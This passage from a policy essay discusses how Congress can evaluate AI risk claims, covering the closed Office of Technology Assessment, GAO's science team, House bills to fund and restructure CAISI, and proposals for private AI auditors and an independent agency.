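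A clearer example comes from Congress, though it did not concern security. Luz Rivas, a Democrat on the House science committee, wanted a federal agency to study how data centres' use of energy and water affects nearby communities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports her saying that the Republican majority threatened to withdraw a related bill if she proposed this, so she didn't. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume their ideas would be adopted. If her account is right, the threat kept the proposal from coming to a vote.

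Officials can also gain from making a threat look bigger. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for long-range missiles. The Army and Navy thought there were only a few. The Air Force put the number higher. It may have believed its own figures, but they also helped its case for more money for its own missiles and bombers. By September, after studying new satellite photographs, the agencies had cut the joint estimate to between 10 and 25.

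No comparable case is publicly known for AI, but the incentive exists. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that there might suddenly be a lot of interest in strengthening CAISI if "some scary thing happens". An institute that expects more money after a scare has a reason to make its results sound frightening. Developers have a similar incentive, because a model that alarms governments also sounds impressive to customers.

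Two of the better protections against both errors are publication and an estimate from a second agency, such as the Army and Navy's figures in 1961.

### The technology office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own experts to help it judge such claims. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when many members felt they depended too much on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff worked with panels of outside experts and interested groups, and usually gave Congress a set of options instead of one recommendation.

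The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) described what attacks of different sizes would do to American and Soviet cities. OTA's work on President Reagan's missile defence plan resembles today's arguments about AI more closely than that study does.

In a 1984 paper for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, concluded that the chance of a near-perfect missile defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon wanted OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA stood by it. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), OTA warned that the missile defence system's software might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, because nobody could test it under those conditions.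 Officials deciding whether to trust an AI weapon face much the same difficulty.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics said that its studies took too long, repeated the work of other bodies and leaned towards the Democrats. A full study often took more than a year, so members sometimes had to vote before it was ready. Some Republicans, including the congressman Amo Houghton, defended OTA. Closing it saved about $22 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget.

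The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of this work. It began trying out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has grown to more than 100 people. The team writes long studies with policy options, produces two-page explainers and advises committees. This replaces much of what OTA published, and the explainers partly address the complaint about speed.

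GAO has not replaced OTA's board, through which members of both parties helped choose OTA's studies and so had some reason to read the results and defend them. Unlike OTA, GAO has auditors who routinely examine agencies' records, which is how they found the empty posts in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI. But GAO does not run a laboratory that tests frontier models, and it cannot order developers to provide their models.

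The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The same year, in a study commissioned by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing bodies instead, partly to avoid duplication. Other legislatures, including the British and European parliaments and Germany's Bundestag, kept their technology offices.

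American lawmakers now rely partly on informal arrangements. On 19 November 2026, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety and innovation. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) calls it the first in Congress with that focus. The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief its members. Unlike OTA, it has no research staff or budget of its own, so its members will learn most from whoever has time to brief them, and companies can easily afford to send people.

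### The House bills and a larger CAISI

The main bill to strengthen CAISI has support from both parties but offers little money. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. CAISI would get the money only if Congress also provided it in a separate budget law.

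Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". According to FedScoop, he thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount despite the spending ceiling, but the House Science Committee lists it as withdrawn. By offering an amendment and then withdrawing it, a member can make a point without forcing a vote that would break the rules.

Chairman Babin took a similar position. He said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he fully supported raising the amount, but during the meeting he also warned against doing so in a way that would endanger the bill. Obernolte offered and withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The committee did agree to have CAISI study AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

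AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no step after the committee's vote. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A broader proposal would provide more money but with a more divisive condition. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would get $300 million over three years and could pay experts more than the usual federal limits.

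Democrats objected to the draft's overriding of state laws, while some Republicans said that regulation could harm innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer judged in July that the argument over state laws had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Few of the objections concerned CAISI, so its extra money was lost mostly because of disagreement over other parts of the draft.

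The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow, describes an even larger CAISI. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year to run. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to send urgent warnings directly to the White House.

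A large part of the plan is a secure computing centre with no connection to outside networks. Some tests require a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A spy who stole them could run the model anywhere. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for the centre. That is far fewer than a developer needs for training, but many times the 28 that US Central Command acquired for its classified network in 2025. Without such a centre, CAISI could not safely hold the weights, so it would have to skip those tests or run them on someone else's machines.

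The cost is modest by defence standards. Even the highest annual estimate is about half of what Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would save by halving its weapons-testing office. Duplication is a fairer objection, since the NSA and the national laboratories also work on AI security. In response, the memo proposes sharing the laboratories' computers for less sensitive tests. Some overlap is useful, because two teams that test the same model can find each other's mistakes.

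A more powerful CAISI might also attract more political interference, because a president has more reason to choose a loyal director if that person can interrupt a cabinet meeting with a warning. The memo proposes independent reviews by GAO and the National Academies, which could expose poor work, but probably only years later.

Writing CAISI into law would offer limited protection. The law that created OTA stayed in force, but the office closed when its money ran out. A law also failed to protect the Pentagon's testing office from cuts. A statute makes an agency harder to abolish quietly and may help its staff plan, but it does not guarantee them a budget or a leader who wants to hear their findings.

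### Private auditors and an independent agency

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also have CAISI license private organisations to audit AI models. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations. The federal pay limits would not apply to these auditors, so they could pay market salaries.

The history of financial auditing is a reason for caution about private AI audits. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect auditors. An AI law could include both measures from the start, and could also have a neutral body assign auditors so that developers could not choose the most lenient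 one. But the government would have to hire the inspectors from the same small pool of experts.

Another idea is to move CAISI, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in a growing industry. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into its own agency within the department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has nuclear expertise and powerful computers. The Department of War knows most about military uses, but it is a large customer of the companies CAISI would be judging.

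Congress has separated promotion from oversight before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Complaints continued after the split. In 2007 Barack Obama, then a senator and presidential candidate, said the commission had become captive of the industry it regulated. Others blame it for making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build.

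The nuclear commission can refuse a licence to a plant whose owner will not let inspectors in. If Congress made CAISI independent without giving it a similar power, CAISI would still need developers' consent to see their models.
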